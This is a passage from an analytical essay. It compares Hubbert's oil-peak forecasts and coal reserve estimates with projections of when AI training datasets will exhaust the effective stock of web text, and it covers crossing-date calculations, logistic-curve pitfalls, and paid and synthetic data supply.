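M. King Hubbert, a geologist at Shell, wanted to predict when output would peak, which the depletion formula cannot do. *Nuclear Energy and the Fossil Fuels* (Hubbert, 1956) began with the same observation as Jevons. US crude oil output had grown 7.9 percent a year from 1880 to 1930, doubling every 8.7 years. Ten more doublings from the 1903 output of about 100 million barrels would give 100 billion barrels a year, which no finite resource could support for long. Growth had already slowed after about 1930.

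Hubbert then used two facts about any resource of fixed size. Annual output starts at zero and must eventually return to zero. The area under a graph of annual output against time is the total amount produced, which cannot exceed the stock.

Hubbert drew the curve for the United States on a grid in which each rectangle represented 25 billion barrels. He estimated total production at 150 billion barrels, so the area under the curve could be no more than six rectangles. Producers had already extracted a little over two rectangles' worth. Output was still rising, so the peak was still to come, but old wells decline slowly, so the curve also needed room for a long tail. Under those conditions, he found it almost impossible to draw a curve that peaked much later than 1965.

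He also tried a total of 200 billion barrels. The extra 50 billion equaled eight fields the size of the East Texas oil field, then one of the country's largest, but it delayed the predicted peak only to about 1970.

US oil output did peak in 1970, as Hubbert's higher curve had predicted. Oil & Gas Journal's *World peak oil production still years away* compares the 3.5 billion barrels produced that year with the 3 billion on his curve, which was too low by a seventh. Hubbert's preferred estimate, 150 billion barrels, had put the peak five years too early.

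For most of the next four decades output declined, as Hubbert had expected. Then companies learned to extract oil from shale and other dense rock by drilling sideways through it and cracking it with high-pressure water. The U.S. Energy Information Administration's *United States on track for record crude oil production in 2026* (2026) reports a record 13.7 million barrels a day for 2025, over 40 percent more than in 1970, and forecasts 13.8 million for 2026. That is about 5 billion barrels a year, so the 50-billion-barrel difference between Hubbert's two estimates equals about ten years of output. The Journal of Petroleum Technology's *US crude output hits new high in 2025* (2026) reports that the agency expects further growth in 2027, partly because shale wells keep getting more productive.

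Hubbert's national curve had only one peak, but his method allowed for "one or several maxima", and he gave Illinois as an example. Early prospectors there found oil by studying the few places where rock showed at the surface. They soon ran out of such places, and output fell for 25 years. In 1937 exploration companies began using the seismograph, which locates buried rock structures from reflected vibrations, and three years later output reached a new and much higher peak. Shale oil later raised national output to a new, higher peak too. Hubbert's 1956 curve did not include it because his total covered only oil that companies could extract by the methods of the time.

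### Reserves and resources

Geologists distinguish reserves from resources. Resources are all the oil in the ground, including undiscovered oil. Reserves are the part in known fields that companies can extract profitably with existing methods. At the start of 1956, the United States had proved reserves of 30 billion barrels and produced 2.42 billion a year. Dividing reserves by annual production suggests that the country would run out in 12 years. Hubbert avoided this mistake by also estimating undiscovered oil, and he expected producers to extract another 97.5 billion barrels.

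Estimates of reserves tend to grow because people keep exploring and because better methods turn resources into reserves. In Illinois, for example, ordinary pumping could recover another 0.5 billion barrels from existing fields, and forcing water into the rock would bring out 1 billion more. A change of method could triple the reserves without anyone finding a new field. Across the country, companies were extracting only about a third of the oil in the fields they worked.

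Hubbert had already seen one large revision to an oil estimate. A few years earlier, the geologist L. G. Weeks had estimated that the Middle East would produce 155 billion barrels in total. By 1956 the region's proved reserves alone had reached 230 billion barrels of oil and related liquids, and Hubbert raised the estimate of total production to 375 billion barrels of crude oil.

Estimates can also shrink when the amount of coal in the ground has not changed. Earlier surveys had put the world's coal at about 6,000 billion tonnes. Newer ones excluded beds that were too thin or too deep to mine, which left about 5,000 billion, and then subtracted the half that miners were expected to lose during extraction, which left 2,500 billion.

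Choosing a high estimate to allow for growth doesn't reliably improve a forecast either. *M. King Hubbert, "Peak Oil," and U.S. Energy Policy* describes a long dispute between Hubbert and Vincent McKelvey of the US Geological Survey, who believed that the country had far more oil. Resilience's *Our Petroleum Predicament* reports that in 1962 McKelvey called an estimate of 590 billion barrels conservative, and that his reasoning implied 885 to 1,000 billion. Unlike Hubbert's figures, these allowed for better extraction methods, and later events favored McKelvey on that point. But anyone who relied on them would have been badly unprepared for the 1970 peak in US oil production, because the methods needed to extract much of that oil were decades away.

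A forecaster therefore has to estimate how much of the stock people will be able to use by a given date, and the same is true for text. The estimated 510 trillion tokens on the indexed web resemble a resource. The effective stock of 300 trillion resembles a reserve, because it depends on how well developers can filter and reuse text today.

### The forecast for web text

Forecasts of a text shortage have already been revised once in this way. The 2022 version of the study by Villalobos and colleagues predicted that developers would use up high-quality text by 2024. The 2024 version moved the date to 2028. Villalobos and colleagues also note that a writer known as Nostalgebraist warned in 2022 that good training data would soon be a bottleneck, and that in 2023 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, estimated a 10 percent chance that a lack of data would stall AI scaling.

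Epoch AI gives two main reasons for the new date. The first is that it now counts more web text as high quality. The original version assumed that high-quality text was about half web pages and half curated sources, such as books and scientific papers. Because curated text is scarce, the total came to only about 10 trillion tokens. Then a 2023 study by Penedo and colleagues showed that models trained on carefully filtered web pages could do better than models trained on curated collections. Another experiment used the Pile, a public collection of web pages and curated sources, and got much better results when web pages made up 40 to 70 percent of it. Web text is far more plentiful than curated text, so counting the high-quality part of it raised the estimate fivefold.

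Epoch AI also raised its estimate of the stock by a factor of 2 to 5 to account for repetition, after Muennighoff and colleagues found that a few passes over the same text did little harm. Together, the two changes raise the estimate from 10 trillion tokens to between 100 and 250 trillion. The published figure of 300 trillion is somewhat higher, and Epoch AI notes that its method had also changed.

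The revision increased the estimated stock by a factor of 30 and delayed the projected date of running out by four years. On the trend line, a dataset takes 3.9 years to grow thirtyfold, so the larger stock is enough to explain the whole delay. Jevons had similarly found that ten times as much coal would have lasted only 65 years longer.

The 2022 forecast was roughly right about when demand would reach its estimate of the stock, since developers trained on more than 10 trillion tokens in 2024. But the estimate was not a real limit, and a year later Alibaba trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion tokens.

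The present estimate could be too low for similar reasons, since it also assumes current methods of filtering and repetition, but it has less room to grow. The first revision replaced a small category of text with the usable part of the whole indexed web, which researchers cannot do again. Using every token on the indexed web, instead of about one in five, would increase the stock fivefold but delay a shortage by less than two years. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that adding private messages and closed platforms would delay it by about a year and a half. Another thirtyfold increase would bring the effective stock to 9 quadrillion tokens, about three times the raw text on the whole web, including text behind logins. An increase that large would almost certainly require synthetic data or data other than text.

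The estimate could also fall, as estimates of world coal did. Part of the 2024 revision depends on repeating text in training, and some newer experiments suggest that large models gain much less from repeated text than the 2023 results implied. If repetition added nothing, the stock would be 60 to 100 trillion tokens, and the trend line would reach it between 2026 and early 2027.

Scarcity may lead developers to find more usable data, just as high oil prices let companies afford exploration and wells that would otherwise lose money. Epoch AI notes that the leading AI companies spend far more on computing power than on data, and expects them to spend more on data than on computing power if data becomes the bottleneck. It expects that spending to produce results, but the results may not arrive when they are needed, as with the extra oil in McKelvey's estimates.

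### Why training does not use text up

The stock of coal or oil limits the total that everyone can ever burn, because burning destroys the fuel. Training on text, by contrast, does not use it up, so the stock of text limits the size of any one training dataset but not how many datasets developers can build from it.

Unlike coal, text can be used more than once. The datasets for four models from 2025, Llama 4, Qwen3, Kimi K2 and GLM 4.5, add up to 105 trillion tokens, more than the 60 to 100 trillion distinct usable tokens on the indexed web. The four developers probably used many of the same pages, and all those pages are still available for the next model.

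The depletion formula therefore does not apply to text, but the mistake of using it is easy to miss because the answer is plausible. With a stock of 300 trillion tokens, use of 10 trillion a year and growth of 2.4 times a year (a k of 0.88), the formula has the stock running out after 3.8 years. A single dataset on the trend line would reach 300 trillion tokens after 3.9 years. The two results are close only because growth is so fast that about three-fifths of total use would come in the final year.

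The calculations for coal and text give different results when growth slows. If developers stopped enlarging their datasets and trained one model a year on 10 trillion tokens, the stock of 300 trillion tokens would last indefinitely, because each model could reuse the same text. A stock of 300 trillion tons of coal, burned at 10 trillion tons a year, would be gone in 30 years.

Hubbert's curve has to return to zero because an oil field's output falls as its oil runs out. But a dataset that has reached the effective stock can stay that size, or grow as fast as people add good new text.

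Better methods also have a more lasting effect with data than with coal, because training does not use up text. A developer can apply a better training method to the entire stock again, whereas a more efficient steam engine only got more work out of the coal that remained. Villalobos and colleagues cite an estimate that improved methods cut the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of 2.5 a year (0.4 orders of magnitude, with a range from 0.1 to 0.8). Only part of that gain comes from learning more from each token, and nobody has measured how large that part is. If it were most of the gain, models could improve about as fast on a fixed dataset as on one that followed the trend line.

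## How to forecast growth that draws on a limited stock

Training doesn't use up text, so the date to forecast is the crossing date, when a single dataset would be as large as the effective stock. Calculating that date takes four numbers.

### The crossing date

Let D be the size of the largest dataset today and S the effective stock, with growth rates gD and gS in orders of magnitude a year. After t years, the dataset is D × 10^(gD × t) and the stock is S × 10^(gS × t). Setting the two equal and taking logarithms gives:

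log10(D) + gD × t = log10(S) + gS × t

t = log10(S/D) / (gD − gS)

In spring 2024, dataset size D was about 10 trillion tokens and the central estimate of the stock S was 300 trillion, so S/D was 30, or 1.48 orders of magnitude. Datasets were growing by 0.38 orders of magnitude a year and the stock by about 0.02, or 5 percent. At these rates, D reaches S after 1.48/(0.38 − 0.02) = 4.1 years, in spring 2028. Villalobos and colleagues used a fuller model and also got a median of 2028, with an 80 percent interval from 2026 to 2032.

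The table gives the number of years from 2024 to the crossing for other stocks, at the low, central and high growth rates from the 2024 regression.

| Effective stock in 2024 (trillion tokens) | 0.27 OOM a year | 0.38 OOM a year | 0.48 OOM a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.0 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| 300 | 5.9 | 4.1 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 | 8.0 | 5.6 | 4.3 |
| 3,000 | 9.9 | 6.9 | 5.4 |

The published interval for the stock runs from 100 to 1,000 trillion tokens. Within that interval, the table's earliest crossing is in 2026 and its latest is in 2032. These match the years in the published forecast, partly by luck. The earliest and latest dates each combine two unlikely values, so an 80 percent interval should be narrower than that range. But the published forecast also uses the compute-based demand curve, which flattens after about 2030 and makes late dates more likely.

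At the central growth rate, a stock ten times as large delays the crossing by 1/0.36 years, or 2.8 years. The dataset at the crossing would be about eleven times as large, because it equals the stock, which keeps growing during the delay. A forecaster can therefore be fairly sure when datasets on this trend would reach the limit but very unsure how large they would be.

An error in the growth rate affects a forecast of dataset size in a fixed year more than a forecast of when datasets will reach the size of the stock. Going from the low rate to the high one raises the projected dataset for 2030 from 0.4 to 7.6 quadrillion tokens, a factor of 18, but changes the date when it reaches a stock of 300 trillion tokens by less than three years.

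The central trend line takes 5.3 years to reach a quadrillion tokens. For the dataset to grow that large before it uses up the stock, an effective stock growing 5 percent a year would have to have been about 785 trillion tokens in 2024, or 2.6 times the central estimate.

### Why past growth gives little warning

It would be convenient to skip the estimate of the stock and find the limit from the datasets themselves, since growth should slow as the limit gets close. The usual model for this is the logistic curve, an S-shaped curve (or sigmoid) that starts out almost exponential and levels off at a ceiling. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, give its equation:

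growth per year = k × y × (1 − y/L)

Here y is the current size, L is the ceiling and k is the initial growth rate. While y is small, the term in brackets is close to 1 and growth is almost exponential. If E is the exponential curve that y follows at the start, the solution is:

y = E / (1 + E/L)

which rearranges to:

(E − y)/E = y/L

The left side is the fraction by which the logistic curve has fallen below the exponential, and the right side is the fraction of the ceiling already used. The two are always equal, so the shortfall that warns of the limit is only as large as the share of the stock that developers have used.

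| Share of the ceiling used | Shortfall below the exponential | Equivalent delay at 0.38 OOM a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 percent | 3 percent | 2 weeks |
| 10 percent | 10 percent | 6 weeks |
| 20 percent | 20 percent | 3 months |
| 50 percent | 50 percent | 10 months |
| 90 percent | 90 percent | 2.6 years |

A dataset of 10 trillion tokens is about 3 percent of a 300-trillion-token ceiling. Nobody could detect a 3 percent gap in the published figures, because dataset sizes vary by more than that from one developer to another. Meta and Alibaba released Llama 4 and Qwen3 in the same month, and Alibaba's dataset was 20 percent larger.

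The growth rate doesn't help either, because it falls by the same fraction. When datasets were at 3 percent of the ceiling, it would be 0.37 orders of magnitude a year instead of 0.38, well within the regression's interval of 0.27 to 0.48. Growth would not fall to the bottom of that interval until datasets reached 29 percent of the ceiling. A regression over many years would take even longer to show the slowdown, because it averages the slower growth with the faster growth before it.

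Villalobos and colleagues ran into this problem when they fitted curves to monthly Reddit submissions to check a model of how text accumulates online. They tried an exponential, a sigmoid, and the product of the two. All three looked reasonable on a logarithmic chart, but on a linear chart the product matched the recent years much better than the others. The exponential alone could not reproduce the slowdown in growth, and the sigmoid alone stopped growing altogether.

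A logarithmic chart hides the difference by compressing it. A shortfall of 20 percent is about a tenth of an order of magnitude, and the datasets in Epoch AI's table span more than ten orders. The Reddit example also shows that growth can slow without approaching a fixed ceiling. In the product curve, the sigmoid represents the spread of internet access, which has a maximum, and the exponential represents a population that keeps growing. Someone who assumed a plain logistic curve would have forecast that growth would stop, which these two causes together don't imply.

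The logistic curve is a favorable case for forecasting because its growth slows slightly from the start. Sandberg and colleagues describe another curve that grows exponentially until it reaches half of its ceiling and only then slows. Below that point, curves with different ceilings are identical, so a forecaster could not tell them apart even with unlimited, perfectly accurate data. Text collection may be closer to this second case, because a developer who has used 3 percent of the usable web can probably find the next 3 percent almost as easily.

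An S-curve fitted before growth levels off gives an unreliable estimate of the ceiling. *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) reports an extremely wide confidence region for the ceiling when the data cover only the early and middle stages of logistic growth. Sandberg and colleagues found that early fits tend to put the turning point close to the present and the ceiling at about twice the current level. They cite repeated forecasts that world oil production would soon peak, and a 2020 study's forecast that the COVID-19 pandemic would end with 14 million infections. By September 2021, there had been at least ten times that many cases.

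A recent example from AI forecasting uses a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted a sigmoid to the time horizons of 15 leading models and got a turning point in June 2025, eight months before the paper. A logistic curve levels off at twice its value at the turning point, so the fit left little room for further growth. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that public models were improving rapidly at skills relevant to AI research. Although the paper also found that these skills were getting harder to measure, rapid improvement seventeen months after the supposed turning point does not look like a curve leveling off.

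Ge and colleagues presented their curve to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not as a firm forecast, and wrote that data alone could not rule out either shape. They also fitted the curve to hours rather than the logarithm of hours, so its shape depends mostly on the last few models.

Sandberg and colleagues recommend estimating the ceiling from evidence other than the growth curve. They cite a rule of thumb that forecasts become reliable once growth has passed a third of the ceiling, but warn that it works only if independent evidence sets that ceiling. For text, that evidence comes from counts of web pages and from experiments on filtering and repetition. A third of the central estimate is a little over 100 trillion tokens, about where the trend line stands in December 2026. So even with a good estimate of the stock, dataset sizes are only now becoming useful for forecasting, and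 the leading developers no longer disclose them.

### A forecast for 2030

A forecaster has to measure demand and supply in the same unit before comparing them, because a mismatch can change the answer severalfold. The trend line projects distinct tokens, while the effective stock includes the benefit of repeating them. One consistent choice is to forecast effective tokens. The trend line then describes how much new text developers would like to have, and the effective stock describes how much new text they can get the equivalent of by repeating existing text.

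The next step is to identify what drives demand, which here is mainly computing power. A training run of 10^29 FLOP in 2030 would need 0.58 quadrillion tokens at the classic ratio of tokens to parameters, or 1.3 quadrillion with fivefold overtraining, compared with 1.9 quadrillion on the trend line.

A forecaster with no model of what drives growth can still do better than assuming a constant rate. *Trend methods*, a textbook section on forecasting, warns that projections with a constant trend tend to be too high, especially over long periods, and describes a damped trend, in which growth shrinks by a fixed fraction each period. *Exponential smoothing*, a research review, concludes that it is still difficult to beat a damped trend applied to every series. If the growth rate of 0.38 orders of magnitude a year shrank by 5 percent every year from 2024, the 2030 dataset would have 0.8 quadrillion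 tokens instead of 1.9. If it shrank by 10 percent a year, the total would be 0.4 quadrillion. But the 2022 dataset forecast proved too low within eighteen months, so damping is only a sensible default.

Supply needs its own forecast, independent of demand. Epoch AI took this approach in its 2024 study of physical limits, estimating a separate range for each constraint. It estimated that data alone would allow training runs of 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP. In each scenario, the forecast is the smaller of demand and supply, since developers use only as much text as they want and can get.

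The table applies this to 2030, with figures in quadrillions of effective tokens. The central estimate for the supply of text alone is 0.4 quadrillion, which is also the low end of Epoch AI's range for text, images, video and audio combined. The central estimates for all four add up to about 1.5 quadrillion, and the high end of the range is 20 quadrillion.

| Demand | Supply of 0.4 | Supply of 1.5 | Supply of 20 |
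|---|---|---|---|
| 0.58 (classic ratio) | 0.4 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| 1.3 (overtrained by 5) | 0.4 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 1.9 (trend line) | 0.4 | 1.5 | 1.9 |

If developers train only on text, the forecast is 0.4 quadrillion tokens whichever estimate of demand is right, so better forecasts of chips and power would not improve it. If the supply is 20 quadrillion tokens, the forecast depends entirely on demand, and more than 18 quadrillion go unused. A large supply makes a quadrillion-token run possible, but a developer that followed the classic ratio would still use only 0.58 quadrillion.

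Using a single value for each input ignores its uncertainty. For a rough estimate that includes it, suppose the growth rate has a normal distribution that matches the regression's interval, the stock has a lognormal distribution that matches its published interval, and the two are independent. The trend line then has about an 80 percent chance of passing a quadrillion tokens by 2030, and text supply has about a 10 percent chance. The chance that both pass it is about 8 percent. The capped forecast has a median of 0.4 quadrillion tokens and an 80 percent interval from 0.16 to 0.92 quadrillion.

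The same calculation with Epoch AI's range for all types of data gives about a 60 percent chance of a quadrillion effective tokens. The midpoint of that range on a logarithmic scale is 2.8 quadrillion, but the central estimates give 1.5 quadrillion, and using that as the median lowers the chance to a little over 50 percent. Most of the rise from 8 percent therefore depends on whether images and video can substitute for text, which few experiments have tested. The result also assumes that a demand curve fitted to text datasets applies to mixed ones.

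The order of the steps matters when demand and supply are close. In this calculation, median demand is 1.9 quadrillion tokens and median supply is 2.8 quadrillion, so taking the smaller of the two medians would give 1.9 quadrillion. Taking the smaller value in each scenario and then finding the median gives only 1.3 quadrillion, because either low demand or low supply is enough to reduce the dataset.

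Demand and supply may not be independent. A boom in AI revenue would pay for both chips and data, and a slump would cut spending on both. This link would make very large and very small datasets more likely than the calculation implies.

These percentages are for effective tokens. If developers get the usual benefit from repetition, 0.4 quadrillion effective tokens of text would come from only about 80 to 130 trillion distinct tokens. Under the strict definition of dataset size, the chance of reaching a quadrillion distinct tokens of public text by 2030 is much lower than 8 percent.

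### Averaging two demand curves

Villalobos and colleagues also combined two projections, but for a different purpose. They gave equal weight to their two demand curves:

F(D) = ½ × [F(D from past datasets) + F(D from computing power)]

F is a cumulative distribution function, which gives the probability that a quantity is below any chosen value. The formula averages the two projections' probabilities, not their token counts. If one projection gave an 80 percent chance that datasets would pass a quadrillion tokens by some year and the other gave 40 percent, the mixture would give 60 percent. Averaging this way is like tossing a coin in each scenario to decide which projection to use.

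Neither projection accounts for the stock of text, so a mixture of the two doesn't either, and it can assign a high probability to datasets larger than all the text available. Villalobos and colleagues considered supply afterward, by finding the date at which their mixed demand curve met the stock. A mixture is a reasonable way to estimate when demand will reach the limit, but a forecast of actual dataset sizes after that date also needs to be capped by the stock.

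Averaging the two curves would be a mistake if one of them were supply. The average of a demand for 1.9 quadrillion tokens and a supply of 0.4 quadrillion is 1.15 quadrillion, nearly three times what is available.

### Supply that responds to price

Both calculations assume the stock grows at its usual pace no matter how much developers will pay for data. In practice, a shortage would raise the price of data, and people would supply more. Each doubling of the effective stock delays the crossing by ten months, according to the crossing-date formula. To prevent the crossing, supply would have to grow as fast as demand, by a factor of about 2.4 every year.

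Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) makes the best case that data will not hold AI back for long. It argues that once AI systems can do AI research, they will develop learning methods that need no more examples than a person needs. Developers could then collect the remaining data quickly. If 1,000 people in each job recorded their screens and wore head cameras, they would produce about 300 years of experience per job in four months. Companies might refuse to share private data with a developer that also serves their competitors, but Forethought expects that developers could offer them more than their expected future profits, for instance in shares. Or a company could have a model trained on its data for its exclusive use.

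The recording plan is large enough to compare with the trend line. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* divides the US labor force into 923 occupations, so the plan would need about 923,000 people. At 40 hours a week, they would record around 2.3 trillion seconds in four months. Epoch AI treats each second as equivalent to 22 tokens of text, which gives a total of about 50 trillion tokens, or a twentieth of a quadrillion. Counting the screen and the camera as separate recordings would double that total.

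Such a dataset could be extremely valuable, because it would show how people do work that almost nobody writes about. But Forethought mainly argues that AI could need less data. If that is right, AI could keep improving with datasets far below a quadrillion tokens, and the trend line would fail because demand for data dropped. Forethought also accepts that limited data already reduces the gains from scaling up pretraining, and could significantly delay the automation of AI research.

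Others expect developers to overcome the shortage by paying for more data. In *A Stargate for Data*, the blogger willdepue estimates current spending on outside data suppliers at roughly $7 billion a year and expects it to pass $100 billion by 2030. He describes the internet as a one-time subsidy to AI and wants developers to replace it deliberately, by licensing private collections, buying companies for their data and paying experts to write new material.

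The market for expert work is growing quickly. Mercor, which recruits professionals to produce training data, had revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70 percent more than a year earlier, and paid about two-thirds of it to contractors, according to 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) suggests that top rates are around $400 an hour.

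None of this comes close to the volumes on the trend line. The ten million full-time typists that Villalobos and colleagues imagined would write 70 trillion words a year, or about 88 trillion tokens, but only if they worked every day without pausing to think. The trend line adds about 1,100 trillion tokens between 2029 and 2030, so they would supply only 8 percent of that year's growth. It would take around 170 million typists to write enough in one year to close the gap between the trend line and the supply of text.

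Actual numbers are far smaller. Mercor has about 30,000 professionals working on its platform each week, or 0.3 percent of ten million, according to ifeng's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese report on people who train AI for a living. The report also describes an advertisement for copywriting work starting at $45 an hour. Someone typing 40 words a minute produces about 3,000 tokens an hour, so each token costs 1.5 cents. At that price, the whole $100 billion a year would buy less than 7 trillion tokens, under half of what Meta used for Llama 3 in 2024. A quadrillion tokens would cost $15 trillion.

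Developers buy expert work to get demonstrations of difficult tasks and standards for judging whether a model has done them well, and they don't pay for this work by the token. Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a report on China's data suppliers, says that a record of a user's actions can sell for 1,000 to 3,000 yuan, and a complete record of a work task for about 10,000. It also says that model developers calculate the return on each purchase and blacklist suppliers whose data is poor. Higher spending may therefore lead to stricter selection as much as to larger volume. The think tank IFP is more skeptical, and argues that paid labeling and user feedback bring only incremental gains, at significant cost and on a limited scale.

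Existing private text is a more plausible source of volume, because nobody has to be paid to write it, but using all of it would delay the crossing by only about a year and a half. Owners may not sell much of it even at higher prices, since those who expect prices to keep rising have a reason to wait. A reader of willdepue's post replied that scarcity strengthens the owners' position, and that many publishers who sold access in 2023 and 2024 now regret it.

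Synthetic data is the only source that developers can expand about as fast as the trend line rises. According to Villalobos and colleagues, OpenAI's models were writing 100 billion words a day in early 2024, about half the output of the ten million imagined typists. If higher prices for data lead developers to produce a quadrillion-token dataset by 2030, machines will probably have written most of it, and its value will depend on how much models can learn from machine-written text.

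### Evidence that would change the forecast

A forecast is easier to correct if forecasters state in advance which observations would count against it. They can rerun the crossing-date formula at any time with new values. If the largest dataset in December 2026 has 100 trillion tokens, as the trend line implies, the projected crossing remains in mid-2028. If that dataset is no larger than Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens, and growth then resumes at the old rate, the crossing moves to the second half of 2029.

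Slower growth in computing power would have a much larger effect. If compute grew only 1.4 times a year from now on and the ratio of tokens to parameters stayed constant, datasets would grow about 1.2 times a year. Starting from 100 trillion tokens, they would not reach the size of the stock until around 2037.

A credible report of a model trained on well over 100 trillion distinct tokens of public human-written text would suggest that the estimate of the stock is too low. Large-scale evidence that repetition adds little would lower the estimate to between 60 and 100 trillion. Experiments showing that video improves a model's language about as much as an equivalent amount of text would make the wider supply range more relevant than the text-only range. For paid data, the number of tokens developers obtain is more useful to track than spending, which could rise more than tenfold and still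 add less than 1 percent of a quadrillion tokens.
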